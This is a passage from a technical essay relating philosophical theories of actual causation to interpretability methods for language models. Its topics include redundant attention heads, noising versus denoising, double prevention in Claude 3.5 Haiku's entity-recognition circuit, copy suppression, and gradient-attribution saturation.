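The 2015 verdict depends on what else Julie could have done. If she could have given nothing, changing her dose alone saves Bob, so she is the whole cause and Jane isn't part of one. If her only alternative was half a dose, the two half doses would still have killed Bob, and both women would have to change their doses to save him. Jane is then part of a cause, although she gave the same dose in both cases.

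Dyrkolbotn then replaces Julie with two people, Mary and Mia, who each give 99% of a dose. Bob still dies if only one of the three acts differently, but he survives if any two do. Each pair is therefore a cause, and Jane belongs to two of the three pairs. Her half dose was irrelevant before but is now part of a cause, even though it is a smaller share of the poison.

The same thing can happen between two analysts of one network. Suppose a strong head adds 2.4 to Mary's margin over John, a weak head adds 1.2, and John starts with a lead of 2.0. One analyst zeroes heads and finds that removing the strong head alone flips the answer, because 1.2 − 2.0 is negative, so she leaves the weak head out of her explanation. The other uses mean ablation, and the average contribution is 1.2 for the strong head and 0 for the weak one. Replacing the strong head's output with its average leaves 1.2 + 1.2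 − 2.0 = 0.4, and doing the same to the weak head leaves 2.4 + 0 − 2.0 = 0.4. The answer flips only when he replaces both, so he reports the pair.

Dyrkolbotn's remedy is a principle he calls presumption: "preemption requires proof". A contributor counts as a cause unless some variable that is not itself a cause shows that it was blocked. The variable for whether Billy's rock hit the bottle shows that his throw was blocked, so his throw is not a cause. No such variable shows that Julie's poison stopped Jane's from working, so Jane is a cause.

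This suits a residual stream, where a strong head's output doesn't stop a weak head's output from reaching the sum. It also makes a head that adds 0.001 a cause. Dyrkolbotn accepts the same result for a 1% dose, because he counts anything that contributes as a cause. Calling a head a cause is then of little use without giving the size of its contribution. The weak head contributes 1.2, whatever the strong head might have written instead.

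### Taking out and putting back

Noising patches an activation from an altered prompt into a run on the original prompt, and denoising does the reverse. They answer different questions about redundant parts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) shows this for a later component that computes either A AND B or A OR B. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, built both gates and an adding gate into a one-layer transformer with two heads. Each head outputs 1, except that the second outputs 1.5 in the adding version. Ablating a head makes its output 0. The later component applies a function to the sum $x$ of the heads' outputs. ReLU($z$) equals $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise.

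| Gate | Function of $x$ | Both heads on | First head taken out | Both heads off | First head put back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU($x$ − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − $x$) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | ReLU($x$) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |

Noising starts with both heads on and turns one off. This breaks an AND gate, so the analyst finds both heads, but an OR gate keeps working with the remaining head. Denoising starts with both heads off and turns one on. This activates an OR gate, so the analyst finds both heads, but an AND gate stays off. Either procedure finds the heads in an ADDER. This may partly explain why Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that the two procedures ranked GPT-2 medium's heads so differently on the Mary-and-John task.

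Denoising is closely related to the 2005 definition. To show that one match caused the forest fire, that definition lets us suppose that nobody dropped the other match. Denoising likewise tests a component with everything else in its altered state. But the definition also lets us alter only some of the other components, and the ten heads require this, because the answer depends on a single head only when exactly five of the other nine are on. Taking one head out leaves Mary ahead by 1.4, and putting one head back into a run with all ten off leaves John ahead by 1.8. An analyst who looks only at the answer therefore finds no effect from any head in either test. If she looks at the margin, she finds an effect of 0.4 in both.

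Denoising can also distinguish the network where heads P and Q saturate an MLP from the one where Q is a backup for P, which ablation could not do. It restores a head's original output during a run on an altered prompt. Suppose the altered prompt doesn't mention Mary and neither head writes anything on it. Restoring P's original output of 3 brings Mary's margin back to 2 in both networks. Restoring Q's original output does the same in the saturating network, where Q wrote 3, but changes nothing in the backup network, where Q wrote 0. Denoising therefore identifies both heads as contributors in the saturating network and only P in the backup network.

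Mueller recommends using both directions. When an analyst has no matched pair of prompts, he suggests ablating a component when it is active and injecting a high activation when it is inactive. Injection is riskier because the component may not have had the injected value on the prompt being explained. For example, injecting a 3 into the idle backup Q would make Q look like a cause.

### Sorting the edges of a circuit into gates

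Chen and colleagues classified the connections in GPT-2 small by comparing a circuit built by noising with one built by denoising. They treated the network as a graph whose edges run from one component to a later one that reads its output. Edges found only by noising belong to AND gates, edges found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and edges found by both belong to ADDER gates.

The experiments covered three tasks: Mary-and-John prompts, completing a range of years with a later year, and choosing between words such as "themselves" and "herself". They also used three search methods. ACDC tests edges by removing them one at a time and keeps those whose removal matters, EAP estimates every edge's effect from gradients, and EdgePruning learns a mask over the edges.

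On the Mary-and-John task, the gates fit Wang and colleagues' findings about the heads. OR gates almost always received edges from heads with the same function. For example, several induction heads feed an S-inhibition head and seem to be interchangeable. AND gates tended to combine heads with different functions. The three name movers fed the output through an ADDER gate. ADDER gates also contributed much more to the output than OR or AND gates, which supports Mueller's view that contributions usually add.

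The counts are much less informative. Chen and colleagues report the share of each edge type, not the totals, and the shares depend on the search method. ACDC returned nearly equal numbers of the three types, while EAP and EdgePruning returned far fewer OR edges. EdgePruning also returned few AND edges because it scores edges separately, so each edge in a two-part gate gets only half the credit.

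The comparison also affects the counts. If the denoising circuit is much smaller than the noising one, many ADDER edges will appear only in the noising circuit and be misclassified as AND edges. If it is much larger, they will be misclassified as OR edges. Chen and colleagues therefore keep the two circuits about the same size. But when two circuits have the same number of edges, the number found only in the first must equal the number found only in the second, so this choice pushes the numbers of AND and OR edges towards equality regardless of the network.

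As a check, they removed one or two edges into the same component and measured the KL divergence, which measures how far the new output probabilities are from the old ones. For AND gates, removing one edge changed the output about as much as removing two. For OR gates, removing one changed it little, and for ADDER gates, removing two changed it much more than removing one. This broadly supports the classification, but KL divergence can make a small contribution to an ordinary sum look redundant. If Mary and John were the only possible tokens in the ten-head example, removing one head would give a KL divergence of 0.011 from the intact output and removing two would give 0.047, more than four times as much, even though the heads' contributions add perfectly.

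Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their combined circuits reproduce the model's output no better than ordinary circuits do. This follows from their analysis, because one edge from each OR gate is enough to keep the gate working. The edges that ordinary circuits leave out matter only when someone removes the circuit and expects the behaviour to disappear.

### Circuits that fit equally well

Because one active input is enough to turn on an OR gate, several circuits can explain the same behaviour equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. The input $X$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Two nodes copy it, so $A = X$ and $B = X$, and the output is $Y = A \lor B$. The possible circuits are neither node, A alone, B alone, and both. To score a circuit, we set every node outside it to 0 and measure how often the circuit's output differs from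 the network's.

The empty circuit always outputs 0, so it is wrong whenever $X = 1$, and its error is $p$. The other three circuits have an error of 0, and the smallest of them, A alone and B alone, are tied in size. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so no rule that treats them alike can break the tie.

More interventions can show which circuit is right. Suppose $X = 0$ and we force A to 1. The network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0 because it doesn't include A. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both. The circuit with only A also fails when $X = 1$. It predicts that zeroing A switches $Y$ off, but B keeps $Y$ on.

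Here we knew which interventions would distinguish the circuits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats finding such interventions in a large network as an open problem and recommends reporting all the equally good circuits until it is solved.

Real circuits vary in this way. Chen and colleagues ran their searches with 30 random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits differed. For Mary-and-John circuits of 1,000 edges, pairs built by noising alone differed by 22 more edges than pairs built by both noising and denoising under ACDC, and by 90 more under EdgePruning. The gap was only 5 under EAP, which finds no OR edges by noising and so doesn't choose between them at random.

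Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Every circuit copied a token from earlier in the text, but the tokens came from different frequency bands. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges, and so did circuits from repeated runs on the same band. Yet a circuit's edges worked about as well on the other bands, and in every model above 70 million parameters the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests detected a difference in small transformers that the researchers had trained to use two different rules, but they could have missed an advantage of about one or two percentage points.

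### Has anyone found overdetermination in a language model?

The name-mover circuit already shows overdetermination for yes-or-no answers. It is harder to show the kind Mueller had in mind, in which a later component responds the same way to some of its inputs as to all of them.

The OR gates that Chen and colleagues found are probably the closest evidence. Denoising restores what a component wrote on the original prompt, so a silent backup would not have shown up as an OR edge. The induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head must therefore have been carrying some signal, which distinguishes overdetermination from preemption. But Chen and colleagues classified the edges using averages over many prompts, and an edge could have little average effect because the model uses it on some prompts and another edge on the rest. Their evidence also comes from GPT-2 small, which is not a large model.

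Joint ablations give weaker evidence because they cannot distinguish overdetermination from preemption. Either could explain the extra damage from removing a whole block in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, and the same is true of the interchangeable copying circuits in Pythia.

Components do not always overlap in this direction. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) examined the components that make language models state too much confidence in their answers. Removing the top ten together had a much larger effect than removing any one, but much smaller than the sum of their separate effects. One would expect this from AND gates or from components in a chain, where removing any one of them destroys the same signal.

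A direct demonstration would need only one prompt and one later component. The researcher would remove some of the component's inputs and check that its output barely moves, then remove all of them and check that it collapses. She would also have to confirm that the remaining inputs did not change when she removed the first ones, because a change might mean they were acting as backups.

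## Causes that work by removing an inhibitor

In the cases so far, the but-for test has missed components that contributed to an output. It does better with double prevention, where a component matters because it switches off something that would have blocked the output, as K switches off D in the small network. Methods that credit only direct contributions fail here, because a component like K may add nothing to the output itself.

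### A model that declines by default

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports a likely case in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "Basketball". When asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, it apologizes and says it can't find a record of him. But without the chat format, it completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". A text predictor naturally guesses, and Anthropic's later training of the model as an assistant discourages this.

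To find out how, Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs. They trained a second network to imitate Claude's MLP layers with 30 million features, few of which are active on any one token. In the graph for a prompt, the nodes are the active features and the edges are their direct effects on each other and on the output. The graph describes the imitation, so they checked it by changing features in Claude itself. They say the method gives them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they publish the successes.

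On the Batkin prompt, features related to sport push the model towards naming a sport, but a stronger pathway leads to the apology. This pathway runs through a group of features that Lindsey and colleagues label "can't answer", which are active when an assistant questions a premise or says it lacks information. Features that are active on all kinds of chat prompts excite this group directly, so the model declines by default. Unknown-name features excite it further. They respond to the tokens of the name and to a generic first-name feature, so they also seem to become active whenever a name appears.

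On the Jordan prompt, every "can't answer" feature was either inactive or weaker than on the Batkin prompt. Features for Michael Jordan excite features for known entities and known answers, which inhibit the "can't answer" features. Separately, the Jordan features and a general "say a sport" pathway both raise the score of "Basketball".

Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by changing the features on these prompts and on two others that asked the model to name a paper by a particular researcher.

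| Prompt | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Switch on known-answer and known-entity features | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Jordan's sport | Inhibit known-answer features | Sometimes answers with words like "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan's sport | Switch on unknown-name features | Does not decline |
| A paper by Josh Batson, a lesser-known researcher | Switch on known-answer features | Makes up an answer instead of declining |
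| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Strongly inhibit known-answer and known-entity features | Eventually declines instead of naming a paper |

Without intervention, the model answered the Karpathy question with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Several known-answer and known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, apparently because the model recognizes Karpathy's name. These features help explain why it named a paper at all, but its choice of paper probably has more to do with its associations between Karpathy and deep learning.

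Lindsey and colleagues describe their results as support for *Do I Know This Entity?*, which had already found directions in language models' activations that detect whether the model recognizes an athlete or a film. That study also found that these directions affect whether the model treats a question as one it can answer.

### Dependence without a direct contribution

A made-up version of the circuit shows why a method can miss the known-name features. Let $k$ be the activation of a single known-name feature, and let the activation of the "can't answer" feature be $d = \max(0,\ 6 - 2k)$. The apology begins with "I", whose logit is $6 + d$. The known-name feature has no other effect.

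| Run | $k$ | $d$ | Logit of the best sport | Logit of "I" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 3 | 0 | 10 | 6 | "Basketball" |
| Jordan, $k$ zeroed | 0 | 6 | 10 | 12 | Apology |
| Batkin | 0 | 6 | 9 | 12 | Apology |
| Batkin, $k$ set to 3 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 6 | A guessed sport |

On the Jordan prompt, "Basketball" leads "I" by 4. Zeroing the known-name feature puts "Basketball" 2 behind, a total effect of −6 on the margin. The feature therefore passes the but-for test, which makes it a cause under both Halpern–Pearl definitions, with a degree of responsibility of 1. In Hall's terms, the answer depends on the feature, but the feature does not produce the answer.

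The direct effect of $k$ is zero, because zeroing $k$ changes nothing if we hold $d$ at 0. The three name movers in GPT-2 small show the opposite pattern, with a large direct effect and a small total effect. Ranking components by direct effect works fairly well for preemption but fails for double prevention, while ranking them by total effect does the reverse.

An analyst who measures the total effect can also miss the feature if she tracks only the logit of "Basketball". That logit is 10 whether or not the known-name feature is active, because the feature changes only the rival's logit. But if these were the only two tokens, turning the feature off would lower the probability of "Basketball" from 98% to 12%. So the analyst needs to compare the answer with the output that the inhibitor would have produced, which she may not know in advance.

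The real experiments give weaker evidence than the made-up network. Lindsey and colleagues report that their interventions had to be quite strong compared with the features' activations on the original prompts. In their first worked example, they inhibit features by clamping them to a negative multiple of their original value. The features never normally take negative values, so Halpern's definitions would not allow a negative value as an alternative.

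Suppose two features, each with activation 1.5, both inhibit declining, so that $d = \max(0,\ 6 - 2k_1 - 2k_2)$, and the analyst has identified only $k_1$. Zeroing it gives $d = 3$, and "Basketball" still wins by 1. Clamping it to −1.5 gives $d = 6$, and the model declines. The experiment correctly shows that $k_1$ inhibits declining, but the answer does not depend on $k_1$ alone. Under the 2015 definition, the cause is the pair, and each feature's degree of responsibility is 1/2.

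Claude may work similarly, because the known-answer and known-entity features both inhibit the "can't answer" group, and other inhibitors may be missing from the graph. Surplus inhibition would also explain why switching on the unknown-name features didn't make the model decline to answer the Jordan prompt. Lindsey and colleagues did not expect that result, and conclude that they have identified only part of the mechanism.

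### Heads that suppress a copied word

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examines an inhibitor in GPT-2 small in more detail. The inhibitor is head 10.7, one of the two negative name movers on the Mary-and-John task. Wang and colleagues had found that it lowers the score of the right name, which is an odd behavior for training to produce but makes more sense on ordinary text.

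In "All's fair in love and war", components in earlier layers tend to predict that "love" will follow "and", because the word has already appeared. Head 10.7 detects this prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, so the model predicts "war" instead. In another example, the model tends to repeat "Adobe" in a sentence about easily guessed Adobe passwords, and the head shifts the prediction towards "passwords". McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression.

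They checked for copy suppression in the head's weights. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. When the head's query is set to the prediction of a single token, the head attends most to that same token 95.7% of the time. They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression, and 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions on ordinary web text remained.

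When copying would have given the wrong answer, this is double prevention, because the earlier components would have stopped "war" from winning and head 10.7 prevents that. Like the known-name feature, the head can help an answer without raising that answer's logit. Unlike that feature, it directly lowers the rival word's logit, so an analyst who measures the margin of "war" over "love" will see a direct effect.

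On the Mary-and-John prompt, the same head lowers the logit of the right answer, Mary. When the name movers raise Mary's logit, they cause the negative heads to attend to her name and lower that logit again. Zeroing the name movers removes both their contribution and the trigger for the suppression. Erasure by MLP layers follows the same pattern, and Rushing and Nanda describe the backup behaviour on this task as partly a by-product of copy suppression.

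McDougall and colleagues measured how large a part. For each component $c$ after the name movers, let $x_c$ be its contribution to the margin on the intact run and $y_c$ its contribution once they ablate the name movers. Its share of self-repair is

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_{i \in C} (y_i - x_i)}$$

where $C$ is the set of all such components. If a head goes from −1.0 to −0.4 while the total over $C$ rises by 2.0, its share is 30%. Together, heads 10.7 and 11.10 account for 39%. This is roughly consistent with the measurements by Gong and colleagues, who found that heads other than the eight backups supplied about half of the recovery. The two studies used different ablations, so the figures needn't match exactly.

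The 2024 version of *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues) explains how negative heads differ from backup heads. Both use the name movers' output to decide where to attend. When the name movers copy "Mary", negative heads attend more to that name and lower its logit, while backup heads attend less to it and so raise its logit less. Ablating the name movers makes negative heads attend less to "Mary" and backup heads attend more, and both changes raise its logit. But these heads do not seem to respond mainly to the direction in the residual stream that encodes the predicted name, so the account is incomplete.

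It is unclear how far the 39% generalizes. McDougall and colleagues found copy-suppression heads in Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, but the heads were weaker in larger models, and the mechanism on the Mary-and-John task did not carry over. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues often saw late-layer features that are active just before a particular word and suppress that word. They suspect, but are not sure, that these features regulate the model's confidence.

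Copy suppression also changes how one should describe heads that seem to promote the truth. Some studies give a model a prompt that contradicts a fact it has learned and look for heads that favour the fact. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) re-examined three such studies and concluded that the heads suppress copying in general, because strengthening them can also inhibit correct facts. If a prompt falsely places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, such a head would help "Paris" by lowering "Rome", but if the prompt mentions Paris, the head could lower "Paris" instead. Calling it a fact-promoting head would mislead an analyst about the second kind of prompt. Campregher and colleagues also found that the heads' behaviour depends on the subject of the prompt, especially in larger models.

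### Can a silent feature be a cause?

In the made-up network, the "can't answer" feature has the value 0 on the Jordan prompt. Setting it to 6 would have produced an apology, so its inactivity passes the but-for test as a cause of "Basketball". On the Batkin prompt, the known-name feature's inactivity is likewise a cause of the apology. The definitions of actual cause allow an inactive feature to be a cause, because 0 is a value like any other.

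Attribution graphs do not include silent features, and the reason is in how they compute an edge. In simplified form, the edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation on this prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection, given the prompt's attention patterns. If $a_s = 0$, every edge out of $s$ is zero. The open-source tool circuit-tracer has the same limit. According to PyPI's *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, it computes the direct effects of each non-zero feature.

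This can also remove the active feature that did the inhibiting. In the made-up network, the edge from the known-name feature to the "can't answer" feature is 3 × (−2) = −6, but the edge from the "can't answer" feature to "I" is 0. A graph that keeps only nodes with some influence on the output will therefore drop the known-name feature. It will show how the model chose basketball over other sports, but not why it answered at all. Lindsey and colleagues avoided this by tracing what fed into the "can't answer" features on the Jordan prompt, rather than only what fed into the answer.

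Attribution graphs assume that only active features matter, and their developers acknowledge that this assumption can be false. Their main example is hallucination, since explaining it requires knowing why the "can't answer" features were off. An analyst who already suspects certain silent features can add them to a graph by hand, but she then loses one of the method's main advantages, which is that it doesn't require a starting hypothesis.

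Counting every silent feature that would have changed the output as a cause would produce too many causes. The imitation of Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, and a feature that promotes "tennis", the French language or a refusal would displace "Basketball" if switched on strongly enough. Even if only one in a thousand could do this, there would be 30,000 silent causes at the last token alone. Each would pass the but-for test, but hardly any would help explain the answer. Considering only normal alternatives might remove many of them, if someone could say which activations are normal on this prompt.

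Anthropic's researchers found the relevant inactive features by comparing two prompts. They looked at features that were active for either Jordan or Batkin, which showed that the "can't answer" features were inactive for Jordan and the known-name features were inactive for Batkin. This changes the question from "Why did the model answer?" to "Why did it answer here when it declined there?" But the list of features depends on which prompts are compared. If the other prompt had been a harmful request, the list would have included features for harm, which must also be inactive for the model to answer about Jordan.

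They also suggest searching for silent features that are "one ablation away" from being active. This would separate the "can't answer" feature, which would become active if its inhibitor were removed, from a tennis feature that nothing in the prompt excites. But it would miss a feature with two inhibitors that are each strong enough to silence it, which is another case of overdetermination. It would also miss the known-name feature on the Batkin prompt, which nothing inhibits. That feature is silent because the model does not recognize the name, and this is the explanation one would want to give for the apology.

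An inhibitory connection exists even when its target is silent, so studying the connections between features across all prompts could reveal it. However, many of the connections found this way are spurious, and a natural way to filter them is to keep only pairs of features that are active together. An effective inhibitor and its target rarely are, so the filter would remove the inhibitory connections too.

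### A step can matter to the next step only

In the explanation of the Jordan answer, the name excites the Jordan features, these excite the known-entity features, these inhibit the "can't answer" group, and the model answers. A link in such a chain is not necessarily a cause of the output. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved her, but the boulder did not cause her survival, since she would have survived without it.

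Mueller cites two conditions from Halpern that together guarantee that if B depends on A and C depends on B, then C depends on A. The first is that A can bring about every value that B can take, and the second is that every causal path from A to C runs through B. The made-up network meets both conditions, because the known-name feature can set $d$ to anything between 0 and 6 and affects the output only through $d$. The boulder story fails the second condition, because the boulder also threatens the hiker directly.

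Mueller argues that components of a real network will rarely meet these conditions. Many neurons feed into B, so A alone can rarely determine it, and there are usually many routes from A to C that bypass B. The whole residual stream at a given depth would qualify as a bottleneck, but it is too coarse a unit to interpret. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so dependence may still be transitive in a chain that fails them. The analyst can't assume this and has to test each component's effect on the output.

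His own case study examines how Pythia-70M, a very small language model, continues a numbered list. Given a text with items 1, 2 and 3, the model predicts "4". Mueller and others had earlier found a circuit of learned features for this task, including a succession feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence. This feature had no incoming edges, so the circuit did not show how the model computed it from the text.

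Mueller reran the search, this time looking for features that affected the activation of the succession feature rather than the next-token prediction. This turned up a chain from layer-0 features that detect particular numbers, through layer-1 features that detect sequences of numbers in any order, to layer-2 features that detect increasing sequences. Another chain led from features that detect commas in general to features that detect commas within lists of numbers. The succession feature had appeared to represent succession in general, but it turned out to respond mainly to numbers.

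These earlier features were causes of the succession feature's activation. The original search left them out because it kept only features with a large enough effect on the prediction itself. That fits Mueller's point, but it does not show that the prediction was independent of them, as survival is independent of the boulder, because effects can also shrink along a chain. Suppose zeroing the succession feature would lower the margin by 1.0, and zeroing a number detector would lower the succession feature by 20%. If the margin responds proportionally, the detector's effect on it is 0.2, and an analyst with a threshold of 0.5 will discard the detector. To show intransitivity, she would need to show that the detector has no effect on the output, for instance because it also triggers something that cancels its effect through the succession feature.

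Keeping every feature that affects some later feature would make the circuit unreadable. Mueller's search also returned features active inside citations containing a number, probably because many of the sample texts had such citations. He recommends keeping some local steps when the aim is to understand how a model will generalize, and using varied texts so that features specific to one kind of input drop out. Someone who only wants to edit or prune the model can limit the list to components that affect the output.

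## Saturation in gradient-based attribution

The tests described so far require rerunning the network at least once per component, which takes too much computation when there are many components. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations when DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla reads a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Researchers therefore often use gradients instead. The gradient of an output with respect to a variable is the slope of the output as that variable changes and everything downstream is recomputed. One backward pass, which works from the output back towards the input, gives the slope for every variable.

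A gradient is in effect a but-for test with an infinitely small change to the input. It therefore fails wherever the output is flat around the input's actual value, a condition researchers call saturation.

### Flat functions

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0 because the function is flat there, although setting $x$ to 0 would reduce the output to 0. The input is therefore a cause of the output under the but-for test, but the gradient doesn't show this.

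Both methods can fail when there are two inputs. An example is $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ with both inputs at 1, which is the forest fire case except that each match can be lit to a degree.

- **Gradients.** The inputs sum to 2, well above the cap, so a tiny change in either leaves the output at 1. Both gradients are 0.
- **Removing one input.** The output is min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, whichever input we remove.
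- **Removing both.** The output is min(1, 0 + 0) = 0.

### Sharing the credit

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients as a remedy. The analyst picks a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of a signal, such as a black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

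With a baseline of (0, 0), the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line is $(\alpha, \alpha)$, where the output is $\min(1, 2\alpha)$. The slope with respect to each input is 1 until $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0 after that, so each input gets 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The two shares add up to 1, which is the difference between the outputs at (1, 1) and at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the shares always add up to this difference, a property they call completeness.

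Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the credit differently. We switch the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, record how much each switch adds to the output, and average over all possible orders. Whichever of $x_1$ and $x_2$ goes first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each gets (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

A third method, DeepLIFT, compares every activation with its value on a reference input. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) introduced it partly because the difference from a reference can be nonzero where the gradient is zero. In our example, the sum rises from 0 to 2 while the output rises from 0 to 1, an average slope of 0.5. Each input changed by 1, so each again gets 0.5. DeepLIFT's scores also add up to the change in the output. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) describes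 them as an efficient approximation to Shapley values.

All three methods divide the credit equally here, but their results can differ when the inputs are unequal. In Dyrkolbotn's poisoning example, which fits the same function, Jane gives half a dose and Julie gives a full dose. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT assign 1/3 to Jane and 2/3 to Julie, while Shapley values assign them 1/4 and 3/4. All three methods give Jane some credit, although she is not a cause under the NESS test.

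Integrated gradients can also assign zero credit to a but-for cause. Take $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0). The input $x_1$ is smaller than $x_2$ all along the straight line from the baseline to (1, 3), so it gets all the credit. Yet $x_2$ is a but-for cause, since setting it to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. Shapley values give each input 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues, who discuss this example, call the choice between these results "somewhat subjective".

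They also prefer integrated gradients because it takes less computation, usually 20 to 300 gradient calculations. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, so adding them in just one of the orders that Shapley values average over takes 10,000 runs of the network, many on partly filled-in images unlike anything in its training data.

The equal shares of 1/2 happen to equal each match's degree of responsibility for the fire because there are only two inputs. For the ten weak heads that together made the model answer "Mary", each head's Shapley value is 1/10 of the answer, but its degree of responsibility is 1/5. The two differ because Shapley values divide a fixed total among the heads, while a head's degree of responsibility is based on how many other heads must change before changing that head would change the answer.

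### Estimating ablations from one backward pass

The same mathematics applies to components inside the network. Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates what would happen if a component had the activation it has on an altered prompt. If $n(x)$ is the component's activation on the original prompt, $n(x')$ its activation on the altered one, and $L$ the quantity we measure at the output, then

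$$\text{estimated effect} = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big)\cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial n}$$

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all the components together. Kramár and colleagues used it to rank components by estimated effect, then measured the top ones by actual patching. The second step corrects overestimates, but a component whose effect is underestimated may never be measured. They therefore looked for causes of underestimation and found two.

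The first problem is saturated attention. An attention head scores how well a query vector at the current token matches a key vector at each earlier token, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. If only one key changes, its weight follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat where the weight is close to 0 or 1. Suppose patching a key moves its score, relative to the rest, from 6 to −1. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.269, a drop of 0.729. The slope at 6 is only about 0.0025, so a linear estimate over the 7-point change gives a drop of about 0.017, roughly a fortieth of the real one.

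The second is cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose ablating a head directly lowers the margin by 1.00, but later components restore 0.90, as happens in self-repair, so the total effect is −0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate becomes −1.00 + 0.99 = −0.01, a tenth of the real effect.

Kramár and colleagues combined a fix for each problem in a method called AtP\*. For queries and keys, they recompute the softmax exactly and use the gradient only for what follows. This takes less than two extra forward passes for all queries and keys. For cancellation, they use GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once per layer with the gradient through that layer set to zero, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Suppose the repair in the example runs through a single layer of a 24-layer network. Dropping that layer gives an estimate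 of 1.00, dropping the head's own layer gives 0, and dropping each of the other 22 gives 0.01. GradDrop divides the sum by 23, which gives 0.053. This is about half the true size but five times the first estimate, so the head is less likely to go unmeasured.

They tested this on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, comparing how many forward passes each method needed to find the components with the largest effects. AtP\* did best, followed by plain attribution patching. Most of the improvement for attention came from recomputing the softmax. GradDrop corrected the estimates for a few neurons whose effects had been badly underestimated, though the evidence that cancellation was the reason is mixed. Of the three most serious cases, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times their total effects, but the third had no direct effect. Cancellation depends on the particular prompt,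 so GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts and is more relevant to explaining a single output.

### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured these errors in five families of newer models by comparing estimates with actual patching. For the five components with the largest effects, they reported the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects. They then tried a correction that also uses the curvature of the output along the patch, applying it in either one step or five smaller ones.

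| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Mary and John | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Mary and John | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, Mary and John | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

On the Mary-and-John task, the correction works well in two of the three models, but in the third a single step overshoots and more than doubles the error. The correction barely helps with factual recall.

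Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds, not from a flat spot at the patched component. The curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. They argue that earlier fixes, including AtP\*, are therefore incomplete, but they did not run AtP\*. They also tested the outputs of heads and MLPs, whereas Kramár and colleagues had found saturation mainly in queries and keys, so both groups could be right about the components they studied.

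Curvature does not help at a truly flat point either. For $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, the slope and the curvature are both 0, so the one-step correction still predicts that setting $x$ to 0 changes nothing. Five steps take the slope at 2, 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4. The last two slopes are 1, so the estimate is −0.8, against a true change of −1. (The method's error bounds assume a smooth function, which this one is not.)

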